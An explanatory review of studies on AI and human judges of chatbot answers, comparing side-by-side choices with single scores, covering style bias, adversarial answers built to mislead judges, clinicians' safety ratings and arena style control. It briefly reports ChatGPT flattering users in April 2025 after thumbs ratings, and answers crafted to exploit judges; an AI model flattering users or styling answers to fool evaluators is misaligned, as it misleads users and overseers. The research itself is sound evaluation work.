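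Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) call it distracted evaluation when a judge's verdict changes because of a feature unrelated to the criterion it was told to apply. In their experiment, reported in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, this happened far more often when judges compared answers than when they scored each one alone.

### The same content in a different tone

The researchers had a language model rewrite existing answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told it to change only the tone and to leave facts, figures and even mistakes as they were. One answer gave the number of people who had boarded a bus as 15, when the correct number was 38. The assertive version called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded. The wordy version reached the same number "upon meticulous examination", and the flattering one began by thanking the user for an interesting problem.

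The judges were four open models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. When comparing, each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. When scoring, it rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

In the first test, the judges assessed pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer and asked the judges again. A flip means the judge switched to preferring the rewritten answer.

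The second test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed these instructions. Both answers in a pair followed all three and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, scored singly | Flips, compared | Ties, scored singly | Ties, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
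| Llama, 3 billion | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of verdicts based on single scores. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most easily, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

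Labels from the second test would be bad training data. Both answers follow the instructions, so training a reward model on a choice between them changes only the weights it gives to style. Scoring each answer separately and giving both the same score would instead teach the model that the style is worth nothing.

The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of style, however. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote only the losing answers and counted only changes in their favour, so a random change of verdict would look like a preference for the new style. Such changes are common. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 13.6% of repeated verdicts on identical pairs differed from the judge's usual one, and rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Those judges' answers involved some randomness, which Tripathi and colleagues avoided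 by reading the probabilities of each verdict directly, but even a judge without randomness can respond to harmless changes in wording. The three styles also had almost the same average flip rates, from 34.9% to 35.5%, as one might expect if rewriting an answer in any style caused some of the flips. Testing a neutral rewrite as well would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone.

### Whether single scores are just less sensitive

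Single scores might flip less because they respond less to everything, including real differences in quality. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would never flip, but it also couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a judge values an assertive tone at 0.3 points and takes off 1 point for each broken instruction. If it scores in whole numbers, two answers that differ only in tone will usually get the same score. When it compares them directly, it can pick the assertive one. The judge weighs tone and instructions identically in both formats, but whole-number scores are too coarse to record a difference of 0.3 points. Something like this probably produced many of the ties in the table. Tripathi and colleagues describe taking a probability-weighted average of the seven possible scores. That would hardly ever produce exact ties, so they presumably rounded.

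Some of those ties may also have been mistakes. In one published example, the instructions forbade the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version used "no" twice. A judge that gave both versions the same score would have missed a real difference.

If coarse scores were the whole explanation, the judge in the example should still prefer a plain answer that follows every instruction to an assertive one that breaks one, because 1 point outweighs 0.3. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by writing answers that broke one, two or all three of a prompt's instructions, then making those answers assertive. One prompt asked for a portable camera advertisement in quotation marks, with up to four words in capitals and the word "innovative".

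When every answer had a plain tone, the two large judges could recognise the better answer whether they compared answers side by side or scored each one alone, especially when the worse answer broke several instructions. Making the worse answer assertive sharply reduced their accuracy in comparisons, most of all when it broke only one or two instructions, but their single scores stayed about as accurate as before. The judges still detected the broken instructions when scoring answers alone, so a loss of sensitivity can't explain the drop. Comparison seems to have made these two judges give tone more weight relative to the criterion they were supposed to apply.

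Another of their tests shows why a format shouldn't be judged only by its stability. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked them again. The weak chatbots rose considerably in rankings based on comparisons. Rankings based on single scores moved less, but they had initially put GPT-4 in the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

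### How well each format detects real differences

The best evidence for the sensitivity objection comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats, and Landesberg checked its verdicts against reference scores:

| Measure | Scored singly | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
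| Correct overall, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores differed least to 94.1% when they differed most. So GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when it had scored them equally. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, though. If they reward style, a judge that also rewards style will look more accurate than it is.

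The advantage also depends on the task. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four answers within a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

A finer scale has limited benefit because judges use few of the available numbers. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three newer judges score about 15,400 answers. They calculate that a scale from 0 to 100 distinguished answers about as well as 7 to 10 equally used levels would, and a scale from 1 to 5 about as well as 3 or 4 would.

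*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a real difference that did not show up in single scores. The researchers adjusted a model to emphasize particular values more in its answers. Scores from 0 to 10 hardly changed with the strength of the adjustment, but the adjusted answers won 55–65% of comparisons.

Not every study favours comparison, even for detecting quality. In *The Format is the Filter*, two of the judges agreed with GPT-4's choice of the best answer about 61% of the time when they scored answers from 0 to 100, but only 53–54% of the time when they compared them. The researchers did not balance the order of the answers, which put the comparisons at a disadvantage. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparing papers disappeared after adjusting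 for where each method's scores tended to fall. The judges ordered the papers about equally well with both methods.

Gondara and colleagues also found that judges can call ties often. When shown two copies of the same answer, two of the three judges called a tie more than 95% of the time, though the third did so only 42% of the time. Recognising a tie is easier with identical answers than with differently worded answers that are equally good. The researchers then trained 66 small models, 45 of them on examples that one judge had ranked highest in one of the formats and the rest on random, long or unfiltered examples. Models trained on the judge's selections mostly did better than those trained on random examples, but the format of the judgements made no detectable difference. The experiment could have missed small effects, and none of the trained models were reward models.

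Tripathi and colleagues recommend single scores for judging correctness and whether an answer follows instructions. They advise against forcing a preference between answers of similar quality, because comparisons exaggerate small gaps. They acknowledge that single scores can be hard to calibrate and may miss subtle differences. Landesberg's results complicate the advice about similar answers, because single scores tie those most often. A comparison that is right two times in three is better than a coin toss for a developer who has to pick one answer. But if the verdicts become training labels, the third that are wrong could teach the reward model to prefer a style.

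### Answers designed to mislead the judge

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that the better format depends on the answers being judged. It tested AI judges on two benchmarks with human preference labels, MT-Bench and the adversarial part of LLMBar. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. The adversarial part of LLMBar has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. One prompt, for instance, asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The good answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the bad one lists nine uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields.

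The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels:

| Judge | Adversarial, scored singly | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, scored singly | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring answers singly was more accurate than comparing them on the adversarial pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. Ties could explain part of the gap on ordinary pairs, since the judges scored those answers in whole numbers. But comparing was also more accurate on a third benchmark, RewardBench-Chat, where the researchers used averaged scores that could separate close answers. GPT-4 judged 95.8% of those pairs correctly when it compared the answers and 88.6% when it scored them singly.

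The adversarial results also help answer the sensitivity objection. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared answers, it was right only 36.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it systematically favoured the misleading answers. Its single scores were little better than guessing, and a judge insensitive to the differences between answers would have done about as well. Insensitivity can't explain the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, whose single scores identified the answer that followed the instruction around 80% of the time, more often than their comparisons did.

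Jeong and colleagues suggest that comparison draws a judge towards superficial features, as when an interviewer picks the more fluent of two candidates over the one with better technical skills. They asked a judge to explain its comparisons, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the bad answer's weakness but given it too little weight, and so chose that answer anyway.

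Single scores had the smallest advantage with the strongest judge, GPT-4o (1.9 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo), so the problem may be less serious in newer models. Adversarial benchmarks measure how easily a judge can be fooled, but not how often ordinary answers would fool it. Training a policy against the judge could make misleading answers more common.

### Assessing each answer before comparing them

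Jeong and colleagues proposed PREPAIR, a method intended to keep the benefits of both formats. The judge first writes a separate assessment of each answer, seeing only the instruction and that answer. It then sees both answers with both assessments and picks the better answer.

For the prompt about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the long list when it compared the answers directly, citing the list's breadth as a strength. When it assessed the list alone, it noted that the instruction was to give a single example, and then chose the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

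PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 gained about 3 points and GPT-4o hardly changed. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR was about as accurate as direct comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but about 3 points less accurate for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

The researchers also tried having the judge write the same separate assessments while seeing both answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then right only 37.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 68.7%, barely better than with direct comparison. For these judges, the benefit came from assessing each answer before seeing the other, and writing more made little difference. Asking human labellers to comment on each answer before choosing might therefore work better if they see the second answer only after assessing the first, though no one has tested this on them.

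The method requires an extra call to the judge for each answer, but developers can reuse the assessments when an answer appears in several pairs. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares how well models follow a written set of values, uses a similar procedure and reports that it reduces some kinds of judge bias.

### Newer judges and human judges

Later tests suggest that stronger AI judges are harder to distract. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, started with pairs that people had already judged. They removed a stylistic feature from the better answer, added it to the worse one, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The first two judges in the table compared answers, while the other two are reward models that score each answer alone:

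| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | Flattery | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 31.8% | 20.6% | 18.8% | 38.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even these percentages may exaggerate Claude's weakness. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

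The reward models show that scoring answers one at a time doesn't guarantee that style won't affect the scores. The models could have learned to reward style from the comparisons in their training data.

Newer judges still differ in how length affects their choices. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias in comparisons by 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost none on MT-Bench. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families favoured padded answers, while Claude preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

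None of these three studies had the same judge assess restyled answers both one at a time and side by side. The closest recent replication, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), used speech instead of text and tested six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a recording was made 6 decibels louder with no other change, the five judges that could compare recordings preferred the louder version 57.8% of the time on average, counting ties as half. When judges scored recordings one at a time, most of the scores did not rise significantly with loudness. One judge gave the quieter and louder recordings identical scores but preferred the louder ones in comparisons.

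When two sentences had the same meaning, the judges also chose the one with richer wording 70.7% of the time. Adding silence to the shorter sentence or repeating it did not make it win, so length alone does not explain the preference. When the judges scored recordings one at a time, they again showed no consistent preference. Emotional delivery, however, affected these single scores as well as the comparisons. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparison makes small differences easier to detect and irrelevant ones more likely to decide the verdict.

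Fifteen people also compared some of the recordings. They chose the louder one 61.2% of the time, slightly more than the AI judges did, and the one with richer wording 54.7% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. They did not score recordings one at a time, so the study can't show whether comparing made loudness matter more to them.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats with people, though it measured how well they judged real quality, not how easily they were distracted. The researchers used different prompts to get Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers either compared the answers in pairs or scored them against detailed rubrics. The ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and comparing took less than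 half as long. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, which matched the intended order 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics. AI judges showed the same pattern.

These lawyers recognised quality better when they compared answers, which fits what Landesberg found with GPT-5. But the prompts that lowered the quality of an answer may also have made it look less polished, so the comparisons may partly reflect that difference in polish. No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge deliberately restyled chatbot answers both one at a time and in pairs.

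## Clinicians' choices set against their own safety scores

On one medical platform, clinicians both choose between chatbot answers and score them for safety, so their choices can be checked against their own scores. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed these judgements in *Preferred, Not Safer* and concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Their results for individual pairs are more reassuring, because when clinicians scored one answer as safer than the other, they nearly always chose it.

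### Two judgements from the same person

On the MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) platform, clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. They also score answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness, accuracy and clinical reasoning. A score of −2 means an answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 or below as a failure. Their data cover 13 models and contain 26,804 comparisons and about 377,000 ratings from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries.

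The analyses that match choices with scores use only 5,168 of these comparisons, about a fifth. In each one, the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores, so a mismatch can't be explained by differences between people, which could explain the mismatches in *Peering Through Preferences*.

Developers also train models on MOOVE judgements. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations from 241 clinicians to align and assess a 70-billion-parameter medical model. The hospital reports that the model improved on its base version in 11 dimensions, including safety.

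### Contradictory and uninformative choices

Elhassan and colleagues calculate two rates for each criterion. Write s(chosen) and s(rejected) for the scores that the clinician gave the two answers:

contradiction rate = share of choices with s(chosen) < s(rejected)

non-informativeness rate = share of choices with s(chosen) ≤ s(rejected).

The second rate includes every contradiction and every tie. For harmlessness the rates were 4.0% and 46.0%, so the two answers had the same score in 42.0% of pairs and the chosen answer was safer in the remaining 54.0%. The same subtraction works for the other criteria:

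| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Excluding ties, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more harmless 93% of the time and the one they had scored as more accurate 97% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a similarly close match between ratings and choices when the same people gave both.

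The paper puts more emphasis on the non-informativeness rate and describes these votes as carrying "no positive safety signal". That is correct, but the clinicians didn't necessarily choose badly, since someone comparing two harmless answers has to decide on other grounds. The scale is also coarse, so a clinician who thought one answer slightly safer might have given both a +1. A better sign of trouble is that 19.8% of the chosen answers had no advantage on any safety criterion, though some of these choices must also have been between two good answers.

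The tied pairs would not change the weight that a reward model trained on these choices gives to harmlessness, as the Bradley–Terry gradient implies. The 54% would increase that weight and the 4% would reduce it. So the choices contain plenty of evidence that harmlessness matters, unlike the example in which every answer was honest. It would be harder to learn how much it matters, because safer answers tend to be better in other ways too. Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on all the other criteria.

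### Pairs in which both answers fail

The worry about shared qualities applies to pairs in which both answers are dangerous. The paper doesn't report how often both answers in a pair failed, or how clinicians chose in those cases. Its section on "joint failures" is about single answers that fail on both accuracy and harmlessness.

Its results nevertheless show that pairs in which both answers failed must be common in some specialties. Clinicians failed 89.9% of the answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) on accuracy or harmlessness. At that rate, about 20 of the 200 answers in 100 pairs would pass. Even if those 20 were all in different pairs, both answers would fail in the other 80 or so. This assumes that each answer appeared in the same number of comparisons, but the pairing would have to be extremely uneven to make shared failures rare.

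When both readings of an ECG are bad, a vote between them records only which was better. The clinicians' scores record that both were bad, so in this case the clinicians noticed the problem, but their votes don't show it. It is unknown whether clinicians who only had to choose would have noticed it as often, because these clinicians had to score accuracy and harmlessness explicitly.

The choice of safety score also matters. Of the ECG answers, 86.9% failed on accuracy but only 24.4% failed on harmlessness. Fewer pathology answers failed on accuracy (36.2%), but more failed on harmlessness (31.2%). A developer who used only the harmlessness score would therefore rate the ECG answers as safer, although most of them were inaccurate.

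MedArena, a separate site for licensed clinicians, lets them reject both answers (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *MedArena*, 2026). It offers four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "neither". Without the "neither" button, a tie could mean that both answers were excellent or that both were dangerous. MOOVE's scores can already separate these cases. Elhassan and colleagues could sort the 5,168 pairs by whether both answers passed, one did or neither did, then see what influenced the choice in each group.

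### What predicts a clinician's choice

To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers fitted logistic models, which work like the Bradley–Terry formula but predict the choice from differences in listed features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (loss with the features) / (loss without them).

The loss is the one used in Bradley–Terry training. A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the features don't help at all, and 1 means perfect prediction. If the model without features is a coin toss, its loss is 0.69. A pseudo-R² of 0.551 reduces this to 0.31, the loss of a model that gives every actual choice a probability of 73%. The last column converts the other results in the same way:

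| Features | Pseudo-R² | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call the first group the safety signal and the second the surface signal. They divide each group's pseudo-R² by the total for all three groups, which gives safety a 48.3% share and surface features 51.6%. They conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences.

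These shares are misleading because the groups overlap. The first two values add up to 1.139, more than the 0.731 that all the features achieve together. Adding safety to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, while adding surface features to safety raises it by about 0.18. Either group can supply the remaining 0.41 or so, since answers that clinicians found accurate and harmless were usually clear and complete too. The regression can't show which of these qualities the clinicians responded to.

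"Surface" is also a poor name for the second group because completeness can be a matter of safety. An answer that recommends bleach for mould but omits the warning against mixing it with vinegar could injure someone. IatroBench, a medical safety test developed by Gringras, scores harm from what an answer leaves out separately from harm from what it includes. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge to imitate MOOVE's clinicians. Its instructions for judging clarity and completeness include "no material omission".

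Clinicians can evidently tell clarity and completeness apart. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) asked eight intensive care specialists to score a medical model's answers out of 5. The model scored highest on communication and clarity (4.10 on average) and lowest on relevance and completeness (3.06). A fairer test of superficial influence would group completeness with accuracy and harmlessness, then measure how much length and clarity add beyond those three. Even clarity isn't entirely superficial, because a doctor might misread a confusing dose instruction.

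The result for refusal and escalation, such as advising that a more senior doctor see the patient, means little. Only a few per cent of answers included either, so these features couldn't have explained much of the variation even if clinicians cared about them a lot.

Surface features had the larger share in all six specialty groups with at least 100 comparisons, from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues say this confirms that medical expertise does not weaken the "fluency trap". But the study had no group without medical training, so it can't show whether expertise weakens the effect. The same overlap between the groups of features also affects the results for every specialty.

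MedArena's clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their 1,571 votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. A clinician who mentioned only detail may still have checked the facts, and if both answers were accurate, detail was a sensible reason to prefer one. The reasons therefore don't establish that clinicians put accuracy second. Controlling for length, formatting and citations hardly changed MedArena's ranking of models, and the rankings with and without these controls had a correlation of 0.96.

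### From individual choices to rankings of models

The paper's title is based more on its comparison of whole models. The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a model that Elhassan and colleagues describe as more conservative. A hospital that looked only at the preference ranking would miss this large difference. But the safer model ranked second, so this example doesn't show that clinicians generally prefer dangerous models.

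The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failure, but its results for the individual models give a correlation of about −0.06, or practically none. The reported figure would mean that the models clinicians preferred tended to fail less often, making preference a fairly good guide to safety. With 13 models, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so the results neither establish a relationship nor rule out a moderate one.

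The number −0.61 appears again in a table that splits the responses by length, where it is the difference between two correlations:

| Correlation of a model's preference score with its | Shorter responses | Longer responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.61 |
| Harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The accompanying text describes a negative association between preference and safety for both short and long questions, but the table doesn't break correlations down by question length, and only one of its four correlations is negative. Among shorter responses, the models that clinicians preferred were more accurate. The link disappeared among longer responses, which also failed on accuracy about twice as often (49.6% against 24.1%). This pattern is worth investigating because clinicians tended to choose the longer of two answers, though longer answers may have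 come from harder cases.

Other figures in the same table are hard to reconcile. Splitting the data by question length gives escalation rates of 1.1% for the short group and 1.4% for the long group. Splitting by response length gives 5.1% and 7.5%. Two splits of the same answers must have the same overall rate, so these probably used different data or different definitions of escalation.

Clinicians did not test every model on the same cases. Each specialty chose models that suited its work, and models that can read images were more likely to get tasks such as interpreting ECGs. Failure rates also varied widely between specialties. On harmlessness, for example, 31.2% of pathology answers failed, compared with 1.4% of answers about reproductive health.

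Suppose two models are equally safe in each of these specialties, but pathology makes up 20% of the first model's questions and 56% of the second's, with reproductive health making up the rest. The first model will then fail 7.4% of the time and the second 18.1%, which is almost exactly the gap between the paper's two models. The real gap may well have other causes, but the overall failure rates aren't enough to rule out a difference in the mix of questions.

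An unequal mix of tasks can also make preference and safety look unrelated when they aren't. In a comparison, both models answer the same question, so a model given hard questions is compared with others answering the same hard questions. The preference score therefore partly corrects for difficulty, while the raw failure rate doesn't. A good model that clinicians mostly test on ECGs could win most of its comparisons and still have one of the highest failure rates. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the unequal mix and warn against reading their results as controlled estimates of risk. A fairer analysis would compare two models' scores on the questions that both answered. The contradiction rates do compare answers to the same question, and by that measure clinicians' choices mostly agree with their safety scores.

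The earlier version, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, reached the same conclusion with 18,685 votes. Elhassan and colleagues argue that collecting more votes makes a preference ranking more precise but doesn't make it a ranking of safety. They are right in principle, but more votes also wouldn't remove the effect of an unequal task mix.

### Scores given beside a rival answer

No clinician was assigned to score an answer on its own, so the study can show whether people's choices match their scores, but not whether seeing two answers together changed both. Two wrong readings of an ECG might make each other look less alarming, as poor products sometimes do when compared. The scores would then be too lenient, and the choices would still match them. Comparison might also have made the scores more accurate by drawing attention to a dose on which the answers disagreed.

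The order of the tasks could also matter, because experts in the intensive care study voted first and scored afterwards. Clinicians who have just chosen an answer may give it better scores to justify their choice, which would lower the contradiction rate. Having some clinicians score each answer before seeing the next would address both problems.

Comparing each clinician's choices with their own scores also leaves out the considerable disagreement between clinicians. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues examined 1,325 MOOVE pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed. Kappa for agreement between two clinicians on the overall winner was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians who agreed on the overall verdict still often disagreed about which answer was safer. In the 576 pairs with a unanimous overall verdict, kappa was 0.31 for safety, compared with 0.51 for clinical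 soundness and 0.62 for how well the answer fitted the setting.

If a clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time, "safer" meant safer by that clinician's own scores. Checking one clinician's choices against a colleague's scores would be a harder test and would almost certainly produce more contradictions. Some of these would reflect real uncertainty about medicine, which neither format can remove.

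### Reversing votes that conflict with safety

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They fit a Bradley–Terry model as before, but use the accuracy and harmlessness scores to override a clinician's choice when the chosen answer was rated unsafe or inaccurate. In the simplest case, they give the vote to the other answer.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The fitted gap between their scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41 in A's favour. If the clinician had scored A's answer as dangerous and B's as safe in 15 of A's wins, the adjustment gives those wins to B. A then has 45 wins and B has 55, and the gap becomes 0.20 in B's favour.

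The adjustment changed the order of the models, which Elhassan and colleagues present as evidence that safety scores should affect rankings. But taking wins away from answers with low safety scores tends to lower the rank of models with low safety scores, so it would be circular to support the new order by showing that it agrees better with those scores. An independent check would adjust the ranking with one group of clinicians' scores, then test whether the adjusted ranking predicts failures that another group finds on new questions. The unequal task mix is also still a problem, because a model tested on harder cases has more unsafe answers and so can lose more wins.

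Outright contradictions are also rare. Reversing only those votes would mostly reorder models that were already close, and the paper notes that neighbouring models in the original ranking often can't be told apart statistically. Large changes in order would require overriding more votes than the contradiction rates suggest.

Reversing a vote also doesn't help when both answers are dangerous, because a dangerous answer wins either way and the result is still misleading. The adjusted scores are relative, so a model could rank first just because the others were worse. For the ECG questions, a hospital would learn more from the 89.9% failure rate than from any ranking of the models.

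## Public votes and thumbs-up buttons

Clinicians on MOOVE score answers as well as choosing between them. Public chatbot arenas mostly record only the choice, but anyone who visits can vote. Arena voters tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. With ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users judge one answer without seeing a rival. Pleasing features still appeal to them, and OpenAI believes that thumbs ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025.

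### How an arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking, with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each answer.

Researchers also use these votes to test reward models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues checked reward models and AI judges against 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes. On hard prompts, a rule based on verbosity alone agreed with 59.8% of the votes, compared with 68.6% for the best combination of AI judges and 59.3% for one reward model with 340 billion parameters. But when the answers could be checked for correctness, the verbosity rule picked the right one only 46% of the time. A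 reward model can therefore score fairly well on arena votes partly by favouring long answers.

### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes a way to estimate how much length and formatting affect the votes. The method, called style control, adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

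P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + … ).

Here β_A and β_B are the two chatbots' scores, each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale.

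Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two chatbots are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other should win about 56% of the time. Controlling for all four features dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, with 116 chatbots in the main analysis. They measured only the text that was visible when the person voted. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation by which an answer exceeds its rival:

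| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

An 11% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. The estimates for formatting mostly shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, which makes their effects hard to separate. The last column also uses slightly fewer votes (127,092), but that explains little of the change for bold text. Its estimate on those same votes was +20.4% before the researchers controlled for length and language.

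Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in short stretches of text, was more strongly associated with winning than bold text was. This counts somewhat against the idea that voters mainly respond to what catches the eye, since a reader can't see varied vocabulary at a glance. When people voted after one prompt, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% after several prompts. For varied vocabulary, the increase was 16.2% after one prompt and 13.7% after several. Visible cues may matter less once people have more information to judge by, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

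### Whether adjusted rankings are better

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses style control by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

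Large changes in rank after adjustment don't show that the original ranking was wrong. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 chatbots on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Style control may have removed some real quality along with the bias, because clear structure can make an answer more useful and better chatbots may format more.

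Tone is also hard to separate from helpfulness. In a later extension of style control, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Voters may have liked the enthusiastic tone itself, or the enthusiastic answers may also have been more helpful.

On Showdown, Scale AI's arena, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also found that people favoured answers that took longer to load. The report suggests that people associate a wait with careful thought, though slower answers may have differed in other ways.

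None of these analyses can show that side-by-side comparison caused the preference for style, because no matching group rated the same answers one at a time. Someone who likes bold text might also give a bolded answer a higher rating when seeing it alone. The experiments that changed an answer's style and tested both side-by-side comparison and single ratings come closer to testing this, but they used AI judges instead of people.

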